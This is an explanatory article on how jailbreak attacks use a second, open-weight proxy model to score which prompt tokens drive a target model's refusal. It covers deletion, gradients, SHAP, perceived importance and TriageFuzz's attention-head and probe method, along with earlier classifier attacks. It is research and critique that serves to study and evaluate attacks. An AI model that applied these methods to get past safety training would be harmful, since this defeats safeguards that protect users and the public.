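# Proxy models for estimating token importance in attacks on large language models

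## What is token importance, and why would an attacker estimate it on a second model?

A proxy model is a second language model that an attacker runs and inspects in place of the target model, the one under attack. Papers also call it a surrogate, source or substitute model. Several attacks on large language models use a proxy to estimate token importance, a score for how much each small piece of a prompt contributes to the model's output, such as a refusal. The attacker then changes the highest-scoring pieces and sends the edited prompt to the target.

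### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the letter "x" takes up one token or two depending on the model. To continue a text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the software draws the next token from them. Papers and services usually report the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities.

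Before release, developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods: removing unsuitable text from the training data, fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model still answers most requests, but it declines some, opening its reply with an apology.

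A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, though it fell for three models.

Maple and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who can send a prompt and read the reply but has no access to the model's weights, system prompt or internal workings. White-box access adds the weights, gradients and internal activations, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) also calls its attack black-box, although the text classifiers it targets return a confidence score with each prediction. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen,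 Meng and colleagues, 2026) assumes a target that returns only its final reply, which is much closer to an ordinary chat service.

Chen and colleagues also set a query budget, the maximum number of requests an attack may send to the target for each harmful prompt, and test budgets between 10 and 100. Commercial services impose similar limits through rate caps, usage quotas and prices, and may suspend an account after a run of failed jailbreaks.

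The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, but papers define a case differently. Maple and colleagues measure the share of all replies to rewritten prompts that violate the safety standard. Chen and colleagues measure the share of harmful prompts for which any attempt within the query budget works, so their figure grows with the budget. Given 25 queries, an attack with an independent 10% chance of success on every attempt would score 10% by the first measure and about 93% by the second.

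A judge, often another model, also has to decide which replies count as successful attacks. There is no standard definition of success. Some studies accept any reply that does not refuse, while others require the reply to fulfil the harmful request. Automated judges also make many mistakes. When Maple and colleagues checked theirs against human labels, they found that it classed 16.4% of the violating replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as violating.

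### Scoring a token by deleting it

The most direct way to measure a token's importance is to take it out and see how the output changes. Let f(x) be a number that the model computes for the prompt x, such as the probability of a refusal. The importance of token i is then

s(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A positive score means the token raised the output, a negative score means it lowered the output, and a score near zero means it had little effect.

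A toy classifier returns the probability that a restaurant review is negative. Each word counts as one token, and all the probabilities are invented. For the full sentence "The soup was cold and bland", the classifier returns 0.95.

| Word removed | Probability of "negative" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| soup | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| was | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| cold | 0.82 | 0.13 |
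| and | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| bland | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Someone who wanted to flip the verdict with as few changes as possible would change "bland" first, then "cold". In an attack on a chat model, the calculation is the same but uses the probability of a refusal instead of the probability of a bad review.

This formula is called erasure or leave-one-out, and its details vary. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) sets the token's input to zero instead of cutting it. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) replaces the token with "unknown". *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) subtracts log probabilities of a whole reply.

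Deletion scores can understate the importance of words that have similar effects. Suppose that removing "cold" and "bland" together lowers the toy probability by 0.80, to 0.15. The two separate scores add up to only 0.34, because either word is enough to keep the review negative when the other is removed. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) found a related problem in real models when it compared erasure with a gradient-based score on Chinese-to-English translation. Erasure was better at finding the single word whose loss hurt the translation most, but worse when two or more words were changed at a time. This matters because attacks often change several words at once.

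The other weakness is that the gap left by a missing token adds noise to the score. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) reports that replacing tokens with zeros sometimes gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". A likely reason is that text with a gap is unlike the training data, so part of the change in output comes from the gap and not from losing the word's meaning.

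### What deletion costs when the target has to answer

Ranking n tokens takes n + 1 queries, one for the full prompt and one for each shortened version. The soup sentence takes seven. A 30-token prompt takes 31, so an attacker with a budget of 25 queries would run out before trying a single change.

Thirty tokens is also short for a jailbreak. One attack that Lin and colleagues analyse wrapped 130 tokens of extra text around a brief request, so ranking its tokens once would take more than 130 queries. One ranking may not be enough, because every rewrite changes the prompt and therefore the scores. Chen and colleagues rescore each candidate prompt in every round of their attack. Three rounds of deletion on a 30-token prompt would use 93 queries.

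Jin and colleagues' experiments indicate how many queries an attack takes when the attacker sends all of them to the target. On film reviews averaging 20 words, their full attack took between 123 and 166 queries per text, depending on the classifier. Ranking the words took about 21 of these, and testing replacements took the rest. On news articles averaging 885 words, the attack took 3,343 to 4,403 queries.

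An attacker could use fewer queries by deleting words in groups. Liu and colleagues do this with long documents by removing whole paragraphs first, then scoring single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. For a 30-token prompt, testing six groups of five would take seven queries, and scoring each token in the top group would take another five. The total of twelve is far fewer than scoring every token separately would take, but it is still nearly half of a 25-query budget.

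Even with grouping, the formula still needs probabilities, but a chat service returns only text. Without probabilities, f(x) can only be yes or no. In the soup example, the probability of "negative" stays above one half whichever word is missing, so a classifier that returned only its label would give the same answer all seven times, and all six importance scores would be zero.

Chat models usually choose their words at random, so an attacker can recover some of the lost detail by sending each version many times and counting the refusals. But for a six-word sentence, twenty repeats of seven versions take 140 queries. Even then, if a version's true refusal rate is 0.95, the standard error is about 0.05, which is larger than the score of "soup" in the table.

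Some services do return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, supplied them on request, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. That can be enough if the first word of a refusal is among them. Other services return no log probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the documentation for calling Claude models through OpenAI's software, marks requests for them as "Ignored" and the matching field in the reply as "Always empty". Access can also lapse. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported trouble with log-probability requests that had worked until a few days earlier.

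### What a proxy supplies

A proxy removes both obstacles. The attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs the 31 versions of the prompt on it, which takes some computing time but no queries to the target. The attacker can see every probability, as well as the gradients and activations, which allow other ways of scoring tokens. Perceived-importance Flatten, an attack by Lin and colleagues, deletes tokens one by one on the proxy, while TriageFuzz, by Chen and colleagues, computes token scores from the proxy's attention weights. Either way, the attacker can use the entire query budget to try rewritten prompts on the target.

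Using a proxy assumes that the tokens which most affect its output also most affect the target's. The two models' scores need not match. For an attack that changes only a few words, the models need to agree only on which few rank highest, and disagreement about the rest doesn't matter.

The assumption is plausible. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain the answers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters without running all the deletions on it, so they ran them on smaller Llama models. The small models' scores correlated closely with the large model's, at 0.94 for a proxy with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. However, the conditions favored a close match. The models came from the same family, the task was answering harmless questions from supplied documents, and the scores were for whole sentences. Chen and colleagues describe an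 attacker who needs scores for single tokens and whose proxy is independent of the target in architecture, parameters and training data. Refusals also depend on each developer's safety training, so a close match on question answering is only weak evidence of a match on refusals.

Besides token scores, a proxy can supply whole-prompt measures such as the refusal score, which estimates from the proxy's internal activations how strongly the prompt calls for refusal. TriageFuzz uses both kinds of score. An attacker can use token scores to help choose which part of a prompt to edit, and the refusal score to help choose which of several finished versions to develop further.

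A second model can match the first model's verdict without matching its word scores, and vice versa. Imagine another soup classifier that also returns 0.95 for the full sentence, but whose output depends almost entirely on "cold". It would point an attacker to the wrong word. Another classifier might rank the six words exactly as the first does but return 0.40 for the sentence. Its word scores would still be a good guide, despite the different verdict.

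Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Lin and colleagues found that the most important word in a request differed between two Llama 2 chat models of different sizes, even though both refused the request. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a whole-prompt score that separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. Among disguised harmful requests, however, it tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones. They argue that harmful intent is a property of the prompt, while success also depends on the target, how it samples its reply, and the judge.

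For TriageFuzz, Chen and colleagues compared refusal scores across models and found that the models largely agree on which prompts call for refusal. They take this as support for using a proxy's token scores against a different target. But models that agree on which prompts to refuse can still differ on which words matter to the refusal, so the token scores also need to be compared across models.

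## Where did the idea of borrowing another model's word ranking come from?

Researchers used borrowed word rankings to attack text classifiers before anyone used them to attack chat models. A text classifier gives each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative". The attacks of 2018 and 2019 ranked words by querying the target model. From 2020 on, some attacks saved queries by taking all or part of the ranking from a second model.

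### Ranking words by querying the target

In 2018 Gao and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, then misspells only those. One of its scores for ranking words was a form of deletion. Two others suited recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The head score is the change in output when a word is added to the words before it, and the tail score is the change when it is added to the words after it. For "cold" in "The soup was cold and bland", the head score compares "The soup was cold" with "The soup was", and the tail score compares "cold and bland" with "and bland".

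Across eight datasets, misspelling the words with the highest tail scores cut a recurrent classifier's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 7% for misspelling random words.

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, kept the two steps but used synonyms, so that a human reader would still give the text its original label. It ranked the words by the effect of deleting each one, then worked down the list until the target's label changed. For each word, it sent the target several versions of the text with different synonyms and kept the one that lowered the target's confidence most. On film reviews from IMDB, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. The order mattered here too. On a set of shorter reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but changing the same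 share of words at random left it at 68.3%.

The IMDB attack on BERT took 1,134 queries per review. The reviews average 215 words, so ranking the words took about 216 of those queries, or a fifth. The attack on a simpler convolutional network took 524 queries, and ranking took about two fifths of them. If a second model supplied an equally good ranking without querying the target, the attacker would save only the ranking queries, because they would still have to test the replacements.

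An attacker could avoid nearly all queries to the target by building the whole text on a second model and sending the target only the finished version. Both teams tested this, with different results. Gao and colleagues found that texts made against one recurrent network cut the accuracy of others from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. But two other classifiers were still 84% and 85% accurate on the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues had used to fool BERT. The type of change may explain the difference. A misspelling turns a word into an unknown token for any model with a similar dictionary, while TextFooler picks each synonym for its effect on one particular model. An attacker can compromise by borrowing only the ranking from the second model and still testing replacements on the target.

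### Explain2Attack: learning the ranking from other data

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, took that compromise. They adapted a method called L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, had designed to explain a model's predictions by picking out the few inputs that best account for each one. Explain2Attack works as follows:

1. The attacker finds a labelled dataset that resembles the target's data. For a classifier of film reviews, restaurant reviews from the website Yelp will do.
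2. A selector network reads each review, gives every word a score, and picks k words, favouring those with high scores.
3. A second network, the substitute classifier, receives only those k words and predicts the review's label.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions more accurate, which pushes the selector towards words that reveal the label.
5. The attacker discards the substitute classifier and runs the selector once on each text to be attacked. The selector's scores give the order in which to try replacing words, and the rest of the attack follows TextFooler.

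In mathematical terms, the selector should choose the set of words X_S that has the most mutual information with the label Y, meaning that knowing those words removes as much uncertainty about the label as possible. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for real text, so training maximises a lower bound on it:

I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[log q(Y | X_S)] + constant

Here q(Y | X_S) is the probability that the substitute classifier gives to the correct label after reading only the selected words, and E is the average over the training data. Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice, but gradient-based training needs quantities that vary smoothly. L2X therefore adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax, which gives each word a weight close to 0 or 1.

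In L2X, the labels were the outputs of the model being explained. Hossam and colleagues used the dataset's own labels instead, so the selector learns nothing about the target during training. It learns which words indicate sentiment in reviews generally, and the attack works to the extent that the target relies on the same words.

The words that are enough to predict a label are also not always the ones an attacker needs to change. In the soup example, either "cold" or "bland" alone keeps the review negative, so an attacker would have to change both. A selector limited to one word could choose "cold" and give "bland" a low score.

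Hossam and colleagues compared Explain2Attack with TextFooler on three sets of film reviews and three kinds of classifier: BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. The reviews average 215 words in the IMDB set, 100 in the Amazon set and 20 in the MR set.

| Target | Reviews attacked | Selector's training data | Queries: TextFooler | Queries: Explain2Attack | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: Explain2Attack |
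|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | Yelp | 981 | 874 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| BERT | MR | Amazon | 182 | 184 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional | IMDB | Yelp | 444 | 405 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Convolutional | MR | IMDB | 113 | 109 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional | Amazon | IMDB | 379 | 349 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Recurrent | IMDB | Amazon | 500 | 441 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| Recurrent | MR | Amazon | 118 | 114 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
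| Recurrent | Amazon | IMDB | 393 | 369 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

The two attacks were about equally successful. The target's accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between them in all eight cases. Explain2Attack used 3% to 12% fewer queries in seven cases and 1% more in the eighth. It changed more words in every case.

The extra words explain why the savings are so small. On IMDB, the selector removes about 216 ranking queries per review, yet the totals fell by only 107, 40 and 60. The attack must have spent the other 110 to 180 queries on additional replacements, because the selector's order was worse than the one TextFooler got from the target. The paper also reports queries per changed word, a measure that improves automatically when an attack changes more words than it needs to. Explain2Attack looks much better on this measure (44.5 against 76.6 for the convolutional network on IMDB).

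Even these savings may be optimistic, because Hossam and colleagues report the substitute dataset that gave the best result in each case. A real attacker would have to choose a dataset without knowing the results.

### Adding information from the target

A year later, in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, the same group (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021) tried to improve the selector by training it on the target's outputs. They sent the reviews in the substitute dataset to the target and used the probabilities it returned in place of the dataset's labels. The attack's success rate hardly changed. Queries per attack fell by 4% to 14% in three of four tests but rose from 440 to 653 in the fourth.

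Those averages exclude the queries needed for training. Two of the tests that saved queries used IMDB as the substitute dataset, and labelling its 25,000 training reviews would take one query each. With savings of 14 and 33 queries per text, the attacker would have to attack about 1,800 and 760 texts, respectively, to break even.

A second version used the target's predictions on 5,000 reviews from its own test set. The effect on the number of queries ranged from a 5% fall to a 1% rise. The training formula, as printed, compares the substitute classifier's prediction for one review with the target's prediction for a different review. That would teach the selector very little about which words matter, so the small effect is unsurprising.

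Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already trained a selector on the target in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, using the target's gradients where they had access to them. Their selector needed fewer runs of the target than word-by-word scoring, but the attack succeeded less often.

### Combining attention with hashing

In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) ranked words by multiplying a score from a second model by a score from the target. The second model's score is an attention weight, which sets how much each word counts when the network combines the words into a summary of the text. They trained this attention model on different data from the target's, using Yelp reviews when the target was trained on IMDB and vice versa. One pass through the attention model scores every word without querying the target.

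The other score measures how far the target's confidence falls when a synonym replaces the word. Testing every synonym of every word would take a huge number of queries, so the attack groups similar versions of the text and tests one from each group. It does the grouping by locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that tends to give similar items the same code:

1. A sentence encoder turns each version of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
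2. The attack draws five random directions. For each direction, a vector gets a 1 if it points to the same side and a 0 if it points to the other, which gives a five-digit code.
3. Versions with the same code form a group, so there are at most 32 groups per word. Two vectors 9 degrees apart have a 95% chance of matching on any one digit and a 77% chance of matching on all five.
4. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times with new directions and keeps the round that gives the fewest groups.
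5. It sends the target one version from each group and records the largest fall in confidence.

The hashing step therefore still queries the target at least once for every word with a usable synonym, and the replacement step queries it again.

Maheshwary and colleagues report using 75% fewer queries on average, but that figure comes from comparisons with four older attacks, including one that took up to 81,000 queries per text. Their results show 12% to 39% fewer queries than TextFooler, although they state a reduction of at least 33%. Success rates stayed within 1.5 percentage points of TextFooler's.

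They also tested each part of the ranking separately. These are the results for BERT on IMDB reviews:

| Word order | Success rate | Share of words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Attention and hashing | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

The attention-only ranking is the only one taken entirely from another model. It beat random order on success and on the number of words changed, so a model trained on restaurant reviews did provide some information about which words affect a classifier of film reviews. However, random order used the fewest queries on all three datasets in the test, and attention alone used the most. The high query count for attention is hard to reconcile with the method as described, since an attention ranking needs no queries of its own and this version changed fewer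 words than random order did.

Random order also did far better here than in the TextFooler experiment, probably because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, while this attack could keep changing words until the label flipped. A good ranking matters most when an attacker can make only a few changes.

Attackers can also learn a ranking from their own earlier attempts. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) fitted a logistic regression to the queries from previous attacks on the same target to estimate which words tend to appear in successful ones. This ranking cut TextFooler's average number of queries on IMDB from 1,134 to 430, a much larger reduction than Explain2Attack's, but the share of words changed rose from 6.1% to 8.7%.

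### What changes when the target is a chat model

Work on attacking classifiers has continued. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) tests candidate texts on surrogate models before sending them to the target, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) builds them using several surrogates. Other researchers have attacked large language models. Lin and colleagues used a version of BERT to score words for an attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) took word scores from a Polish classifier.

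Refusal is harder than sentiment to learn from other data. Explain2Attack could use Yelp reviews to attack a film-review classifier because both kinds of review have the same two labels and use much the same words for praise and complaint. Refusals vary with each developer's safety training, so no dataset can supply labels that are right for every model.

A chat model also gives the attacker much less information for choosing replacements. All the classifier attacks with a borrowed ranking still used the target's confidence to pick each synonym, and this took most of their queries. Explain2Attack needed more than 100 queries even for 20-word reviews. *LimeAttack* (2023) handled classifiers that return only a label by masking different combinations of words and fitting a linear model to estimate each word's importance, but longer texts often need more of these masked samples. An attacker with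 25 queries and only text replies can use neither approach, and so needs a proxy to help compare rewritten prompts as well as to rank words, as Chen and colleagues do with the refusal score.

Success is also harder to define for chat models than for classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the label changes and the meaning does not. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that chat models produce free text and have no single task, so they have no label whose change would mark a success. Judges that count any reply without a refusal as a success are especially misleading for attacks that target important words. The words that contribute most to a refusal are likely to be the ones that state the request, and changing them can remove the refusal by turning the prompt into a different, harmless question.

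## How is token importance computed on a proxy model?

Methods score tokens using the proxy's output probabilities, gradients or attention weights. They also differ in which output they explain. For a sentiment classifier, that output is the label, but the two attacks on chat models use stand-ins for refusal. Perceived-importance Flatten uses how a model completes a sentence about the prompt's intent, and TriageFuzz uses a pattern in the model's internal activations.

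### Gradient times input

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The gradient of an output f with respect to a token's embedding shows how fast f changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

s(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and ∇ᵢf(x) is the gradient. If "bland" had the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.1, 0.05), its score would be 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The score estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming f kept changing at its current rate, so the method is a quick approximation to deletion. It needs white-box access to the proxy, and it scores all the tokens with one forward run and one backward run, in which the software works back from the output to compute the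 gradients.

Some studies use only the size of the gradient. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain that this measures sensitivity, or how strongly the output would react to a change in the word. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding measures saliency, or how much the existing word contributed to the output.

The approximation fails where f flattens out. In the soup review, "bland" is enough to keep the verdict negative, so a slight change to "cold" may have no effect. The gradient for "cold" would then be close to zero even though the word matters. Integrated gradients is a method that reduces this problem by starting from a neutral baseline b, such as a text of blanks, and moving towards the real text in m steps:

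s(i) = (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(e − b)) · (eᵢ − bᵢ)

In the early steps neither word has had its full effect, so both have a noticeable gradient. The method takes m forward and backward passes instead of one.

Computing gradients on a large model also takes a lot of memory, so *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* trained small Polish classifiers as proxies. The paper argues that a proxy must perform well on the task, because the scores only show what mattered to the proxy's own prediction. It dropped one classifier for a cyberbullying dataset because the classifier gave every message the same label. That classifier was still 86.6% accurate, because most of the messages had that label, so a proxy can have high accuracy even when its word scores are useless.

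### SHAP

SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In this case, the players are words. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much f changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [f(earlier words and i) − f(earlier words)]

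The soup review shows how this differs from deletion. For simplicity, only "cold" and "bland" are ever removed, and the other four words always stay. The probability of "negative" is 0.15 with neither word, 0.74 with only "cold", 0.82 with only "bland" and 0.95 with both.

| Order of arrival | Change from "cold" | Change from "bland" |
|---|---|---|
| "cold", then "bland" | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| "bland", then "cold" | 0.13 | 0.67 |
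| Average | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The averages add up to 0.80, the full effect of removing both words. Deletion scored the two words at only 0.13 and 0.21. SHAP should therefore be better than deletion at finding groups of words with similar effects.

SHAP needs only the model's outputs, but a great many of them. A 30-token prompt has about 1.07 billion subsets of tokens, so the software estimates the averages from a sample. SHAP also runs the model on texts with many words missing, which are even less like the training data than a text with only one missing, so the noise that affects deletion scores affects SHAP too.

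The Polish study misspelled or replaced the words that each method ranked highest and counted how often the proxy changed its answer. On the RoBERTa classifier, averaged over five test sets, changing SHAP's words changed about 13% of answers, compared with 11% for integrated gradients and 6% for the plain gradient. Words chosen by the plain gradient did about as well as random ones. The paper gives the formula for gradient times input but labels this result "Vanilla Gradient", so the poor result may come from measuring sensitivity instead of saliency. On another classifier, PolBERT, SHAP's words changed 11% of answers, fewer than the 13% for AGR, which apparently combines attention with gradients.

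### From sub-words to words

Most of these methods score tokens, but attackers usually want to change whole words. The proxy and the target may also split the same word differently, so token scores from one model may not line up with the tokens of the other. The Polish study gives each word the average score of its tokens:

I(W) = (1/|S(W)|) Σ a(t), for every token t in S(W)

S(W) is the set of tokens that make up the word W, |S(W)| is the number of those tokens, and a(t) is the score of token t. If a model splits "flavourless" into "flavour" and "less", with scores of 0.10 and 0.30, the word's score is 0.20. The study leaves out punctuation, so a full stop attached to a word does not affect its score.

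Averaging token scores can push long words down the ranking. A word with three tokens scoring 0.30, 0.03 and 0.03 averages 0.12 and ranks below a one-token word with a score of 0.15. If the attacker added the scores, the longer word would get 0.36 and rank first. Adding suits SHAP better because its scores are shares of a total, and a word's share is roughly the sum of its tokens' shares. However, adding favours words that the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

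TriageFuzz uses the rewriting model, rather than a fixed formula, to choose phrases based on the token scores. Given the prompt and its scores, the model picks one to three phrases that contain high-scoring tokens and ignores common words such as "the" and "to". The choice therefore depends partly on how that model interprets the prompt, so the attack's results do not show how good the raw scores are.

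### Perceived importance

Lin and colleagues score tokens by their effect on how a model describes the intent of a prompt. The steps are simple:

1. Add the words "This intent is" after the prompt, followed by a gap.
2. Record the logits that the model gives to possible words for the gap.
3. Remove one token from the prompt, keep the added words, and record the logits again.
4. Take the size of the change as that token's perceived importance, then repeat for every other token.

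The paper describes the measure only as the change in the logits. For a later step, in which the attack compares candidate replacement words, it gives a formula that would also work here:

PI(i) = Σᵥ (zᵥ(x) − zᵥ(x without token i))²

Here zᵥ(x) is the logit of word v after the full prompt, and the sum covers the ten words that the model originally ranked highest. In a simplified example, the prompt is "Where can I buy fresh bread?" and the sum covers only two words, "clear" and "honest", with invented logits of 6.0 and 5.0. If removing "buy" changes the logits to 4.0 and 5.5, the perceived importance of "buy" is 4.0 + 0.25 = 4.25. If removing "fresh" changes them to 5.9 and 5.1, "fresh" scores 0.02.

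The gap comes at the end so that the template works on two different kinds of model. BERT is a masked model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. A chat model learns to predict the next token from the text before it. With the gap at the end, both have the same text to go on. The attacker puts a mask token in the gap for BERT, or simply stops after "is" for a chat model, and reads the prediction. Both models calculate it in the same way:

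P(v | text) = exp(h · Wᵥ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(h · Wᵤ / τ)

In this formula, h is the model's hidden state at that position, Wᵥ is the vector for word v, and τ is a temperature that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. A template with words after the gap, such as "This is a ___ intent", works on BERT but not on a chat model, because a chat model would have to fill the gap before reading the last word.

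Perceived importance needs only the proxy's logits at one position. Like deletion, it takes n + 1 runs for n tokens, but BERT is small enough that the runs take very little compute. Lin and colleagues' complete attack took an average of 1.4 seconds with a large version of BERT and 18 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Three templates led to success rates between 99.8% and 100%, and the average harmfulness of the replies ranged from 3.73 to 3.87 on a five-point scale. The template's exact wording therefore seems to matter little, although success rates were so close to the maximum that this test could hardly have shown a difference in the quality of the importance scores.

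Some evidence suggests that the method picks up the effects of safety training. Lin and colleagues compare scores from two versions of Llama 2 for a five-word harmful request. The base version, which has had no safety training, gave each word between 19% and 22% of the total score. The chat version gave 37% and 21% to the two words that expressed the harm and 12% to 16% to each of the others. This is only one request, though, and their default proxy is BERT, which has no safety training and cannot refuse anything.

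The score also doesn't distinguish a word that makes the intent look worse from one that makes it look more innocent if both change the completion by the same amount. A change in how a model completes a sentence about intent also need not change whether the model refuses. Perceived importance therefore measures how the proxy interprets a prompt, and evidence about the target is needed to link it to refusal.

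### How TriageFuzz scores tokens

TriageFuzz uses attention weights. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. An attention head updates the state of one token by mixing in information from others:

aᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d), output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

The vector q comes from the token being updated. Each token i that it can attend to has a key kᵢ, which is used to compute its weight aᵢ, and a value vᵢ, which contains its information. The weights add up to one, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. A layer has many heads, each with its own weights, so the attacker has to choose which heads to use.

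Chen and colleagues choose a single head, as follows:

1. They run the proxy on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and on harmless prompts. At every layer, they save the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can draw on the entire prompt.
2. They reduce these vectors to their main directions of variation and measure how well a straight boundary separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The reference layer is the earliest one where the separation passes a threshold and then stays near or above it in all later layers.
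3. They stack the hidden states of N harmful prompts from this layer as the rows of a matrix X. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into three parts, X = UΣVᵀ. They keep u₁, the first column of U, which has one number for each prompt.
4. They switch off one head in an earlier layer by setting its output to zero, run the harmful prompts again and compute a new vector u₁′. The effect of the head is Δ = 1 − cos(u₁, u₁′), where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way.
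5. After repeating this for every head below the reference layer, they keep the head with the largest Δ for the rest of the attack.
6. To score a new prompt, they run the proxy once and read how much attention the last token pays to each token through that head. These weights are the token scores.

Choosing the head takes many runs, but the attacker does it only once. The default proxy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. If the reference layer were the sixteenth, there would be 480 heads to test, and with 100 harmful prompts that would take 48,000 runs. After that, scoring a prompt is as cheap as it can be. For a 30-token prompt, the methods compare like this:

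| Method | What the attacker reads from the proxy | Runs of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Gradients | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| SHAP | Outputs | As many as the sample needs; about 1.07 billion for an exact answer |
| Perceived importance | Logits at one position | 31 forward |
| TriageFuzz | Attention weights of one head | 1 forward, after a one-off search |

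The same forward run supplies the refusal score for the whole prompt. This comes from a probe, a small model trained to read a property from another model's activations. Chen and colleagues use logistic regression on the last token's hidden state h at the reference layer:

refusal score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from the harmful and harmless prompts, and its score lies between 0 and 1. The training prompts are labeled by the dataset they came from, not by whether the proxy refused them, so the score estimates how much a prompt resembles AdvBench requests. If the two datasets also differ in length or phrasing, the probe can learn those differences, which can also influence the choice of reference layer.

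### Does u₁ measure refusal?

The choice of head depends entirely on u₁, which may have little to do with refusal. The matrix contains only harmful prompts, so there are no harmless ones to help separate refusal from everything else the prompts have in common. Chen and colleagues normalise the hidden states but do not mention subtracting the average hidden state before the decomposition. Without that step, the first singular vector, u₁, can mostly reflect what the prompts share.

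Suppose, for example, that three prompts have the hidden states (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). They differ only in the second number, but the first is so much larger that it dominates the decomposition. As a result, u₁ is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which contains no information about how the prompts differ.

Suppose one head had added 3 to the first number of every prompt. Removing it would leave (7, 1), (7, 0) and (7, −1), with u₁ unchanged. A head that pushed every harmful prompt equally far towards refusal could therefore get a Δ of zero. Subtracting the average would not help, since that would also remove any equal push. The method favours heads whose effect varies between prompts, even if the variation is unrelated to refusal.

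The formula also has a small inconsistency, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and software may return either u₁ or −u₁ for the same matrix. If the sign flips, Δ = 1 − cos would assign the maximum score of 2 to a head that changed nothing. The algorithm in the paper's appendix avoids this by taking the absolute value of the cosine and converting it to an angle, so it is safer to follow.

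Other researchers measure each attention head's role in refusal more directly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by how far their outputs point along a "refusal direction" in the model's activations. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) weakens heads one at a time and records the change in a probe's refusal score. TriageFuzz already has a probe, so it could have used this second approach without training anything new.

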